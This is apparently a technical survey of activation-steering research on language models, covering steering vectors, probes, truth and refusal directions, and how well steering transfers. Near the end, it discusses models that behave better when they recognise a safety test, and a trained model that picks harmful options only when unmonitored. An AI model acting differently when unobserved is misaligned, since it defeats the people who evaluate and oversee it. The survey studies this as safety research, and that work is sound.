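Billa built families of prompts with two possible answers, using consistent templates and about 22 prompts per answer. Billa then computed a difference-in-means vector for one answer, added it to the prompts with the other answer, and measured the change in the target answer's probability. Over 24 families, the highest linear accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest change in probability, depending on the model (five were tested). For a concept like continent, the highest accuracy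 was 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts related to parity (odd versus even), accuracy was below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

The correlation was still 0.86 in Qwen 7B and 0.84 in the Llama model among families with accuracy above 0.1, so it does not depend only on the gap between concepts with zero accuracy and the rest. But when Billa compared tasks with different formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. There is therefore good evidence that the predictor can rank concepts in a common format, but not that it can compare unlike tasks.

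Billa sorts concepts into three groups. If even the small trained network can't recover the answer, the concept is not yet present at that layer and no steering method can work. If the network recovers the answer but the logit lens doesn't, the information is present but not aligned with the output, so a difference-in-means vector fails while a more complex method might work. If the logit lens recovers the answer, the difference-in-means vector works.

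Billa describes the middle group as nonlinearly encoded, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. The logit lens checks only one linear readout, as Billa acknowledges. A concept could lie perfectly along a direction that the output matrix does not read, and a later layer could move it into one that the matrix does read. Steering refusal doesn't seem to require output alignment, since a middle-layer vector worked in Billa's test.

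Billa also split the prompts by whether Gemma 2 2B answered them correctly. At the best layer for each of five tasks, linear accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model got right and between 0 and 0.17 on prompts it got wrong. The low accuracy on wrongly answered prompts is almost guaranteed, because the best layers were at or near the last one, and at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own answer. The split also doesn't show which inputs steering would push the wrong way, and neither do the main correlations, which use average changes in probability.

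The same limit applies to *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026), which measured the overall refusal rate. That rate can rise even if steering stops some prompts from being refused. Khan and colleagues steered with directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. For each direction, they found the smallest tested strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. Directions with many close neighbours in the dictionary usually needed less strength, with a rank correlation of up to −0.546.

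### Does unreliable steering imply a nonlinear representation?

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable because a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. In the earlier paper, Braun and colleagues also allow that steering may be unreliable because the training data fail to produce consistent differences. Braun acknowledges in the thesis that the results are correlations and that a coherent linear representation might cause both high agreement and reliable steering.

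Low agreement can occur even when the representation is exactly linear. Suppose the difference for each training pair is b + l when A is the matching answer and b − l when B is. Here b is the behaviour direction, which is the same for every pair, and l is at right angles to b and represents the letter. The average over balanced pairs is exactly b. If l is √15 times as long as b, each difference is four times as long as b and the agreement is 0.25, about the level in the least steerable datasets. Steering with b could still work on every input if the later layers responded to b in the same way each time.

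Braun's comparison of prompt types also weakens the inference that disagreement between activation differences is the main cause of unreliable steering. Adding instructions or examples to the training prompts made the differences agree more, but did not produce a large or consistent drop in anti-steerable inputs. Their share fell from 33% to 26% when an instruction replaced the answer, stayed at 33% when an instruction was added and the answer kept, and rose to 41% when examples were added and the answer kept. The differences may have agreed more partly because all the pairs for a behaviour contained the same contrasting instructions. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets with the same kind of prompt, but raising it does not reliably improve steering.

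Braun also tried other ways of separating the positive and negative activations. Linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for the spread of the two groups, separated them completely even in a less steerable dataset. This separation is not evidence for or against a linear representation, so it does not show that averaging missed a good direction. The test used the same 1,000 activations that had determined the direction, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, even with random labels.

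#### Noisy or misleading data

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the effect of noise with artificial activations that each contained a known concept direction and a random mixture of 20 to 120 unrelated directions, so the concept was linear by construction. They computed a difference-in-means vector from 400 pairs and compared it with the true direction. Over 6,000 runs, how well the two matched had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.90 with agreement. A perfectly linear concept can therefore score poorly on these predictors if its vector is badly estimated.

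That mechanism probably isn't the main problem in Braun's datasets. In the artificial data, the unrelated content was independent of the concept, so a large enough sample would bring the vector arbitrarily close to the true direction. Braun's vectors were already fairly stable. In most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. The 150 pairs were included in the 500, which raises the similarity, but pure noise would still have given only about 0.55.

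A stable steering vector can still be wrong. For example, if the option that shows the behaviour is usually the more negative one, the vector will contain negativity however many pairs the researcher adds. Tan and colleagues found that the steerability of the same datasets in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77. Misleading questions in the datasets would explain this correlation, but so would behaviours that both models represent awkwardly.

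#### A missing concept or a poor layer

Some models may lack the concept being steered. In Billa's tests on Pythia, a family of open models, 5 of 23 concepts were steerable at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion. Braun's nine least steerable datasets include average utilitarianism and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A 7-billion-parameter model may understand these topics poorly. The nine also include belief in Islam and opposition to abortion. Llama 2 surely has information about these views, but it may have no consistent representation of holding them itself.

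Layer choice matters a lot for Billa's factual tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a vector for "Paris" to prompts whose answer was "London" changed the completions at layer 22 but had no effect at the middle layer. Layer choice is a weaker explanation for Tan and colleagues' results. They repeated their search over layers for the worst datasets, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. But the search ranked layers by average effect, so different inputs could still have different best layers.

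#### Multiple choice and free text

Tan and colleagues, Braun and colleagues, and Bhattarai and Alhanai all scored multiple-choice answers. Tan and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that multiple-choice scores generally correlate with behaviour in free text, and that a response beginning with A or B usually stays consistent with that option. But a correlation between average scores doesn't mean that the same inputs fail in both formats.

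The share of anti-steerable inputs could be lower or higher in free text than the roughly one third that Braun and colleagues found. Free text has no answer letters, so a vector that backfires only when B is the matching answer might work well there, but the side effects of steering can accumulate over a long reply.

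## Steering tests on changed prompts, tasks and models

The steering experiments described so far tested vectors on new questions, but mostly in the same format and under the same system prompt as the training questions. A vector could still fail when the prompt around a question changes, for example because a company writes its own system prompt, or when the task changes, say from answering short questions to writing emails. When the model changes, researchers compute a new vector, because activations in different models are not directly comparable. Tests on several models therefore check whether a method works elsewhere, not whether a particular vector does.

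### Changing the prompt around a question

Tan and colleagues changed prompts by inserting a short statement, either in place of the default system prompt or at the start of the user's message. For the dataset on believing that no humans are watching, the statement was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or the opposite.

They then computed a vector under one prompt and tested it under another, in four combinations. In two, the vector came from the ordinary prompt, and the test message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, the vector came from a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and the test message discouraged it, or vice versa.

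To measure transfer from setting A to setting B, they defined relative steerability as

s_rel = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B),

where s(v, B) is the average steerability in setting B when steering with v, and v_A and v_B are the vectors computed in each setting. They gave the vectors equal lengths, so the ratio compares only their directions.

Relative steerability can be high even when a vector's effect has shrunk. Suppose v_A has a slope of 1 in setting A and 0.4 in setting B, where v_B has a slope of 0.5. The relative steerability is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, although the effect of v_A has fallen by 60%. Most of that loss occurs because the model is harder to steer under the new prompt, even with a vector computed for that prompt.

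Datasets that were easy to steer under the training prompt were usually easy to steer under the changed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.694 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The slopes still fell on average, more so in Qwen, but a rank correlation does not reflect an average drop.

The variance of steerability among inputs was only slightly lower under the changed prompts. The transfer scores are averages, so they don't show how many inputs were anti-steerable.

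Vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The rank correlation between the gap in unsteered logit difference and relative steerability was weak, at −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The gap correlated more strongly with the cosine similarity between the two settings' vectors (−0.63 and −0.86). This partly explains why transfer was better between similar prompts, because two identical vectors always have a relative steerability of 1. A prompt that changes behaviour a lot probably also moves the activations to a region where the later layers respond differently.

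Tan and colleagues see a practical problem here, since people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

They also connect these tests to the linear representation hypothesis. They argue that success under the training prompt is evidence only of local linearity, because a well-behaved function looks linear in a small enough neighbourhood. Changing the prompt is a harder test, though a single added statement may not move the activations far.

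### Keeping the strength fixed

Retuning the steering strength for every new prompt can hide a failure to transfer. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) prevented this by choosing a layer and a strength for each model and method on separate calibration data and then keeping them fixed. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions to test contrastive activation addition and three other ways of finding a direction.

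Some conditions changed the prompts by adding text that gave the model a role, relabeling the options, telling the model to take a particular stance, or encoding the questions. Another condition kept the prompts the same but used a vector computed from a small part of the training data. The table gives the average probability of the matching answer on the refusal questions under contrastive activation addition.

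| Condition | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no steering | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary prompt, steered | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Steered, vector from 10% of the data | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Steered, role text | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Steered, options labelled 1 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
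| Steered, stance instruction | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Steered, encoded text | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Using a tenth of the training data made almost no difference. New option labels lowered the score by at most 0.05, and the role text raised it in three of the four models. The stance instruction lowered the score by up to 0.14, and encoding lowered it by up to 0.27.

These differences don't measure changes in the effect of steering, which would require an unsteered score under each changed prompt. For instance, the 13B Llama model scored 0.86 with both steering and the role text. If the role text alone had raised its unsteered score from 0.67 to 0.85, steering would have added only 0.01.

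The missing comparison matters most for encoded text. Every model scored roughly 0.5 on it, about what a model that could not read the questions would score by guessing between two options. Ding and colleagues interpret the drop as brittle steering because encoding preserves the meaning. But these models are fairly small and may have been unable to decode the questions.

One of the paper's internal measurements fits this explanation. In the 13B model, steering with a direction from a trained classifier shifted later activations in more similar directions across encoded inputs than across unencoded ones. The average cosine similarity between each input's shift and the mean shift rose from 0.595 to 0.907 with encoding. Ding and colleagues conclude that a consistent internal shift does not guarantee control over behaviour. The shifts could also have become more alike because the model represents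 unreadable questions similarly.

The benchmark's robustness criterion is also flawed, because a low steered score under the ordinary prompt makes it easier to pass. The criterion divides the steered score in each changed condition by the steered score under the ordinary prompt, and requires the lowest ratio to be at least 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and method compared on refusal, only Gemma with contrastive activation addition passed, at 0.48/0.58 = 0.83. The 7B Llama model failed, at 0.51/0.77 = 0.66, even though its score in the worst changed condition was higher than Gemma's.

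The paper reports that role text lowered the 7B Llama model's score on hallucination questions from 0.78 to 0.67. The starting score is doubtful because all the model's hallucination results under the ordinary prompt, with and without steering, are identical to those for a different behaviour, willingness to accept a neutral change of goals. This looks like a copying error. Gemma's results do not have this problem, and role text lowered its hallucination score only from 0.80 to 0.75.

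### Changing the task

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering vectors on longer writing tasks. They steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards 36 style preferences, such as bullet points, sarcasm and rhyme. They computed each difference-in-means vector from all the tokens of the models' responses.

This recipe came from research by Anthropic. The company's paper *Persona vectors* describes using such vectors to reverse bad traits that models had acquired in training, but this also made the models less intelligent.

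#### Which traits worked

Subbiah and colleagues first tested the vectors on short questions like those used to compute them. For each trait, they chose the layer and strength that maximised a language model's 0–100 rating of that trait while keeping the text coherent.

Even under these favourable conditions, the results varied widely between traits. Formal tone, bullet points, step-by-step structure and capitals for emphasis were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten least effective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for common styles that affect the whole response. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a steering vector pushes every token in the same direction. For some traits, the effect also depended on the model. Steering for emojis worked well only in Qwen, and steering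 for onomatopoeia only in Llama.

#### From short answers to emails and summaries

They then used the same vectors while the models wrote emails and summaries. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, but tweet style became much stronger.

The rating method changed along with the task. A different language model rated the emails and summaries, using different instructions and a scale from −2 to 2, so a trait could seem to weaken because the new judge was stricter. The comparison also uses the steered scores without subtracting what the model would have scored unsteered. Summaries are short even without steering, so they may resemble tweets more than long answers do. Rating both sets of texts with the same judge, with and without steering, would separate these explanations.

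#### Combining several traits

Subbiah and colleagues also combined vectors to steer for several traits at once. With two traits, the average trait score on the original short questions was 16 to 40 points lower than with steering for each trait alone, depending on the model and the method of combination. With four traits on the writing tasks, most methods produced no visible trait expression or a score below zero.

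Some of this loss comes from averaging the vectors. One method scales every vector to length one, averages them and multiplies the average by a fixed α. In Qwen at layer 20, α was 58, so each vector had a length of 29 with two traits and 14.5 with four. If the vectors are at right angles, the combined vector also shrinks, from a length of 41 to 29. This can explain why the text became more coherent as Subbiah and colleagues added traits with this method. They suggest that α may need to rise with the number of traits.

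Another method added each vector at a separate layer and at its own tuned strength, so dilution cannot explain its results. With two traits, the scores still fell by 27 points in Qwen and 19 in Llama, and coherence was only 41 and 48 out of 100, respectively. The vectors may have interfered with each other, or together they may have changed the activations too much. Pairing each vector with a random vector of the same length as the other trait's vector would help distinguish these explanations.

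### Steering that transferred well

Reducing needless refusals is one of the clearer successes of steering. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé computed steering vectors from 256 training examples and tested them on new requests from the same dataset and a different benchmark of needless refusals. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the models answered before and after difference-in-means steering.

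| Model | Same dataset | Different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.64 → 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.35 → 0.54 |

In three of the four models, the gain was larger on the unfamiliar benchmark, partly because there was more room to improve. Goyal and Daumé tested five methods, and the share of answered requests rose in all 20 combinations of model and method on the original dataset and in 18 of the 20 on the unfamiliar benchmark.

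These rates are averages, but a very high rate still limits how often steering could have backfired. The 3B Llama model answered practically every request in the original dataset, so steering could have caused almost no refusals there. A rise from 0.43 to 0.58 could still include many cases in which steering backfired.

The steered models mostly kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, and mostly still refused plainly harmful requests. However, they became less safe under adversarial prompts. Although the intended effect of steering transferred, the finding that it preserved safety was therefore only locally valid.

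#### Vectors trained on one example

A vector derived from a single input can sometimes affect a model's responses to many others. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors found by optimisation instead of averaging. The procedure adjusts a vector until a chosen response to one prompt becomes more or less likely.

One test used a model from Poser, a collection of models that other researchers had trained on scenarios with a harmful and a harmless option. This model chose the harmful option only when the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. The experimenters trained each vector on a single monitored scenario, where the model chose the harmless option, and then tested it on the other scenarios.

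Adding the best vector switched the model's choice from harmless to harmful in 93.4% of monitored scenarios, and subtracting it switched the choice from harmful to harmless in 83.4% of unmonitored ones. Poser had also tested contrastive activation addition, using only monitored scenarios. That vector made the model choose the harmful option whether it was added or subtracted, so it did not control the choice in both directions.

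Adding the optimised vector to unmonitored scenarios should have left the harmful choices unchanged, but it reversed 15.9% of them. The reported success rates are for the best of several vectors, and the results varied with the training example. In a separate test on refusals in Gemma 2 2B, only three of 24 vectors changed the behaviour on more than 70% of the test prompts.

A vector trained on one prompt may transfer unusually well in the Poser model. The model was trained on many scenarios with the same two-option format and the same rule about monitoring, which could have created a single internal mechanism for switching its behaviour. A behaviour that developed during ordinary training might have no such mechanism.

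### Changing the model

The broadest test across models covers methods other than difference-in-means steering. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters:

- DoLa compares the final layer's token probabilities with those read from an earlier layer and favours tokens that have become more likely. It adds no vector.
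- A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples. The experimenter adds it to the residual stream when the model gets a prompt without examples.
- A task vector is the activation from a prompt with worked examples. It replaces the activation on a prompt without examples.

The DoLa paper reported results only for the original Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.32 in the original Llama 7B and slightly in Pythia, stayed the same in five models and fell in three. DoLa relies on correct answers gaining probability gradually through the later layers. In the models plotted, correct and incorrect answers both gained probability suddenly at the same layer, so DoLa's comparison with earlier layers did little to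 separate them.

Function and task vectors are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt. Da Silva and colleagues tested them on 11 simple tasks, such as antonyms, capital cities and translation, and compared their accuracy with that of a five-example prompt. The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which steering recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example prompt's accuracy.

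| Part of five-example accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, tuned | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

All three columns use the best layer for each combination, and the tuned column also uses the best strength and number of heads. Each score is the best of many, so the results are biased upward. Tuning more than doubled the share that recovered 90%, which means many failures at the default settings were due to those settings, not to the model being unable to respond to a function vector. The default was 2 or 16 heads, but in Mistral 7B, for example, the function vector for capital cities had little effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it improved until it included about half.

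Da Silva and colleagues could not explain the differences between models. They found no clear pattern across architectures. They also checked whether a second stage of pretraining caused the sudden rise that undermines DoLa, but the intermediate versions of OLMo released by its developers showed the rise much earlier.

These failures are a reason not to generalise from a few models, but they are not direct evidence about difference-in-means vectors. Tan and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to those. They found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too, although the rank correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.59 when the prompt changed. Success in one model is therefore some evidence that the same dataset will produce a useful vector in another, at least on average.

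### Steering a model's belief that it is being tested

AI companies have begun to use steering in safety tests before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, a problem known as evaluation awareness. If steering could stop the model from recognising the test, the results might give a better idea of how it behaves in deployment.

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, for the safety assessment that accompanied its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. According to Hua, an AI safety researcher, Anthropic used evaluation-related directions from sparse autoencoders and vectors from contrasting texts such as "The following is a fiction/real scenario". Steering made the model less likely to say that it was being tested and sometimes more likely to give misaligned responses.

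*Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports a misalignment rate of 0% without steering and 8% after subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness, and calls the 8% "more realistic". The rise is a reason to distrust the 0%, but it does not make 8% an estimate of the rate in deployment. Subtracting the vector may have caused misbehaviour by disrupting the model in some other way. It may also have removed only part of the model's recognition that it was being tested, because a model can stop mentioning a test and still respond to signs of one.

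Control vectors can help show whether a steering effect comes from a vector's meaning or from disturbing the activations in general. gentic.news reports that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute replicated the steering in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Like Anthropic, the team computed vectors from pairs of texts describing an evaluation and a deployment. It also tested many control vectors. Suppose a vector for evaluation awareness raises misbehaviour from 0% to 8%. If control vectors of the same length raise it to 7%, almost all of the increase could be a general effect of disturbing the activations. If they leave it at 0%, the vector's meaning probably matters.

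Another approach is to test steering on a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and made it act as if deployed. This is better evidence that the method can work, because the experimenters knew which behaviour to expect. As with Poser, though, deliberate training may have produced a simpler mechanism than an ordinary model has.

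The method also needs a steering strength that removes the recognition without damaging the model, and such a strength may not exist. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a blog post, describes a small test on the Gemma 3 models. It used a vector for "owl" minus "hawk" to make the models wrongly call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl, and checked their coding ability at the same strengths. The usable range was narrower in larger models, and the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

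The coding check had only five questions, and the experiment used a very simple steering method. The experiment's author suspects that a well-known fact is harder to override than a vague impression of being tested. But if steering in a safety test is too weak to remove evaluation awareness, an unchanged misalignment rate is not evidence that the model would behave well when deployed.

Even if a vector removed all recognition and did nothing else, the measured rate would apply only to the test scenarios. Safety testers choose these scenarios to tempt a model to misbehave, so they are not a sample from the target distribution of real users' requests.

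## Directions fitted separately to different kinds of input

When a vector works on some inputs and fails on others, it may be because each kind of input has its own direction and the vector averages them. This could also explain why the activation differences point in different directions in the datasets that Braun found hard to steer. To test this, researchers group inputs by task, topic or where their activations lie, and fit a direction to each group. They then compare the angles between the directions and try each direction on the other groups.

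Directions fitted to two random halves of the same group differ because each half is a limited sample. The angle between those two directions is the baseline, and directions from different groups are evidence of separate mechanisms only if they differ by a larger angle.

A single vector can work for every group of inputs even when the groups' best vectors are at right angles. Suppose group A responds only to the first coordinate of the activation and group B only to the second, so their best vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each vector has no effect in the other group, but their sum, (1, 1), has its full effect in both. With seven such groups, however, the sum is √7 ≈ 2.6 times as long as each group's vector, so adding it is more likely to move the activation outside the range where the response is linear. No single vector can work for two groups that need opposite pushes.

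### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

Many studies of this kind use probes, which are classifiers that predict a label, such as true or false, from an activation. A linear probe gives an activation h the score w·h, where w is the probe's direction. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. Adding a constant to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a new task can't lower a probe's AUROC just by shifting all the activations by the same amount.

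Two directions can be almost equally good for reading a concept from an activation and still have opposite effects when added to it. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 1 and 0.01. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83 because both depend mainly on the first coordinate. If the logit difference is the sum of the coordinates, adding (1, 3) raises it by 4 and adding (1, −3) lowers it by 2. When a probe transfers well, that is therefore evidence about what the model represents, but only a steering test can show how the direction affects the output.

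### Truth directions across tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) fits probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Its seven question sets cover general knowledge or trivia (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and mathematics (SVAMP and GSM8K). The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B, at the token that ends the answer.

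Probes transferred well among the three general-knowledge datasets and poorly between most other pairs of datasets. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7. The correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounted for about a third of the variation in transfer.

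"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for cosine similarities approaching 0.5, since two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers. For most pairs of tasks, the numbers used overlapped by less than 15%, compared with more than 30% for the pairs that transferred well. Low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that two probes detect different information, because when several numbers carry the same information, this kind of training tends to keep one and drop the rest. Two probes can therefore use different numbers to detect the same thing.

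They then tried to rebuild each task's direction as a weighted sum of the other six, choosing the weights using the target task's own examples. The rebuilt probe still did worse than the task's own probe, so part of each direction was missing from the others. They also tried a more flexible classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose between them for each input. After training on six tasks, it did no better on the seventh than a linear probe trained on the same six.

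A single probe trained on all seven tasks, however, did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. Adding the seven directions together worked about as well, as in the example of (1, 0) and (0, 1). One direction can therefore distinguish correct from wrong answers on all seven tasks, provided that every task is in the training data. Probes did not extend reliably to a task that was left out. Those trained on six tasks classified an average of 34% of the wrong answers on the seventh as correct, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method of setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but it also cut the share of correct answers recognised from 52% to 24%.

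### Instructions change the directions

Factors other than the task also rotate truth directions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied whether a statement in the prompt is true, rather than whether the model's own answer is correct. Their statements included simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", negations, pairs of facts, counts over lists of cities, and equations with one to three operations. They fitted a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and three other models.

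Changing only the layer could reverse the result. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so it scored false statements above true ones. This would happen if the probe detected that a city and a country belong together, regardless of what the sentence says about them. By the middle layers, the same training data gave a direction that worked on both plain and negated statements.

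Poulis and colleagues then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the word "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual tasks, the directions fitted with and without this instruction were almost at right angles to each other, although the statements were identical. Directions fitted with differently worded instructions were similar.

The instruction also changed how well directions transferred between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks without the instruction and 1.00 with it. A probe trained on two-step equations transferred weakly without the instruction but reached 0.96 with it. One possible reason is that when a model is about to answer a question, its activations for "correct" are similar whatever the subject. The change in the last token from a full stop to a colon doesn't seem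 to be responsible, because the results were consistent when the instructed prompts also ended in a full stop.

Instructions didn't help much with the harder tasks. A probe trained on counting over two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counting over five, while a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. On three-step equations, even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.59 under the "Is the following correct?" prompt. A direction can't transfer to a task if the model hasn't computed the answer, or at least doesn't store it linearly at the probed position.

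Task and template interact in these results. The angle between two tasks' truth directions can change with either the template or the layer used to measure it. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' outputs, so we don't know whether a vector fitted without instructions would also steer badly when the prompt includes them.

### A direction that reads well and steers badly

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested both reading and steering. They argue that general and specific truth directions coexist, so poor transfer between two tasks doesn't prove that a general direction is missing. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, but failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together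 did well on each one.

To explain transfer, Ying and colleagues used a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The weighted version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data (0.83 in the example above). Each domain's own probe separated true from false almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well. The close fit is therefore nearly guaranteed. The result does show that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer, but the weighted version can't predict transfer to a new domain because calculating it requires a probe already fitted there.

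The steering test used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Ying and colleagues added a direction at one layer and measured the change in the correct answer's log probability relative to the wrong answer's. Most directions specific to one domain raised it, with an average change of +0.05. The general direction, which could be used to detect truth in every domain, lowered it by an average of 0.07.

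Both effects are small, changing the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by about 5% and 7%. Comparing them with the effects of random vectors of equal length would help establish how much of the change comes from what the directions represent. All the questions were factual, and the general direction might do better on prompts that invite flattery. It came partly from examples of sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more damage on these factual questions. The experiment is evidence that a direction can read truth well without steering well, but it does not show that a general truth vector fails everywhere.

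### Refusal: different angles, similar effects

For refusal, by contrast, the directions differ in angle but have much the same effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models. The categories included unsafe requests, questions with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities and harmless requests that look dangerous. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to orthogonal.

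Steering with any of the directions produced a similar trade-off. As the strength increased, the models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The refusals differed in style, with some directions producing statements about being an AI, others brief expressions of confusion, and others warnings about harm.

A simple model reproduces this pattern. Let each direction be the sum of a shared part c and its own part sᵢ, with all these parts equally long and at right angles to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the decision to refuse depends only on c, all the directions affect it equally, while the sᵢ can still change the wording. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of features shared between categories and others specific to particular styles or subjects, which supports this model. As in the non-identifiability argument,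 very different vectors can pass the same behavioural test.

The angles alone would be weak evidence that the directions share a component. Ten of the 11 directions start from the average of the same set of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart whatever the categories have in common. That gives a cosine similarity of 0.5, the middle of the observed range.

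The behavioural similarity also has limits. At the highest strengths, the models refused almost everything, so the directions had little room to differ. At lower strengths, the same overall trade-off appeared, but refusals rose somewhat more gradually for some of the categories unrelated to safety. Removing the directions one at a time had much less uniform effects than adding them, which supports Yao and colleagues' argument about adding and removing directions.

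### Curveball steering

If different inputs need different pushes, a steering method could compute the push from the input. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a method that does this by following a curve through activation space. They tested it on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini, a Microsoft model of about 4 billion parameters.

Their motivation is that activations may lie on a curved surface. To measure the curvature, they trained autoencoders, which compress activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. They used the autoencoders to estimate the geodesic distance between two activations, which is the length of the shortest path along the surface. They divided this by the straight-line distance and averaged the ratio over 500 pairs. They found many ratios above 1, which they interpret as evidence against linear geometry, and the distribution of ratios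 differed between concepts.

Factors other than curvature also affect the ratio. The straight-line distance is measured between compressed codes, but the path length is measured between reconstructed activations. If the decoder multiplied every code by 3, the surface would be flat but every ratio would be 3. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree, which can happen because data are scarce. A concept can also have a constant direction even if the activations as a whole lie on a curved surface.

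#### A vector for each cluster

On the corrigibility dataset, Raval and colleagues also clustered the activations of examples without the behaviour and computed a separate vector from each cluster to its matching positive examples. These local vectors differed substantially from the global one and formed groups of their own.

Clustering only one side of the pairs can by itself make the cluster vectors differ. Suppose two clusters of negative examples are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the matching positive examples average (0, 4) for each cluster. Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean gives cluster vectors of (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Their cosine similarity is 0.28, even though the concept is the second coordinate and the first is unrelated variation. The two examples in a real pair share a question, so the positive examples would probably share part of the offset, which would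 reduce the problem. Clustering the prompts before adding the answers would avoid it.

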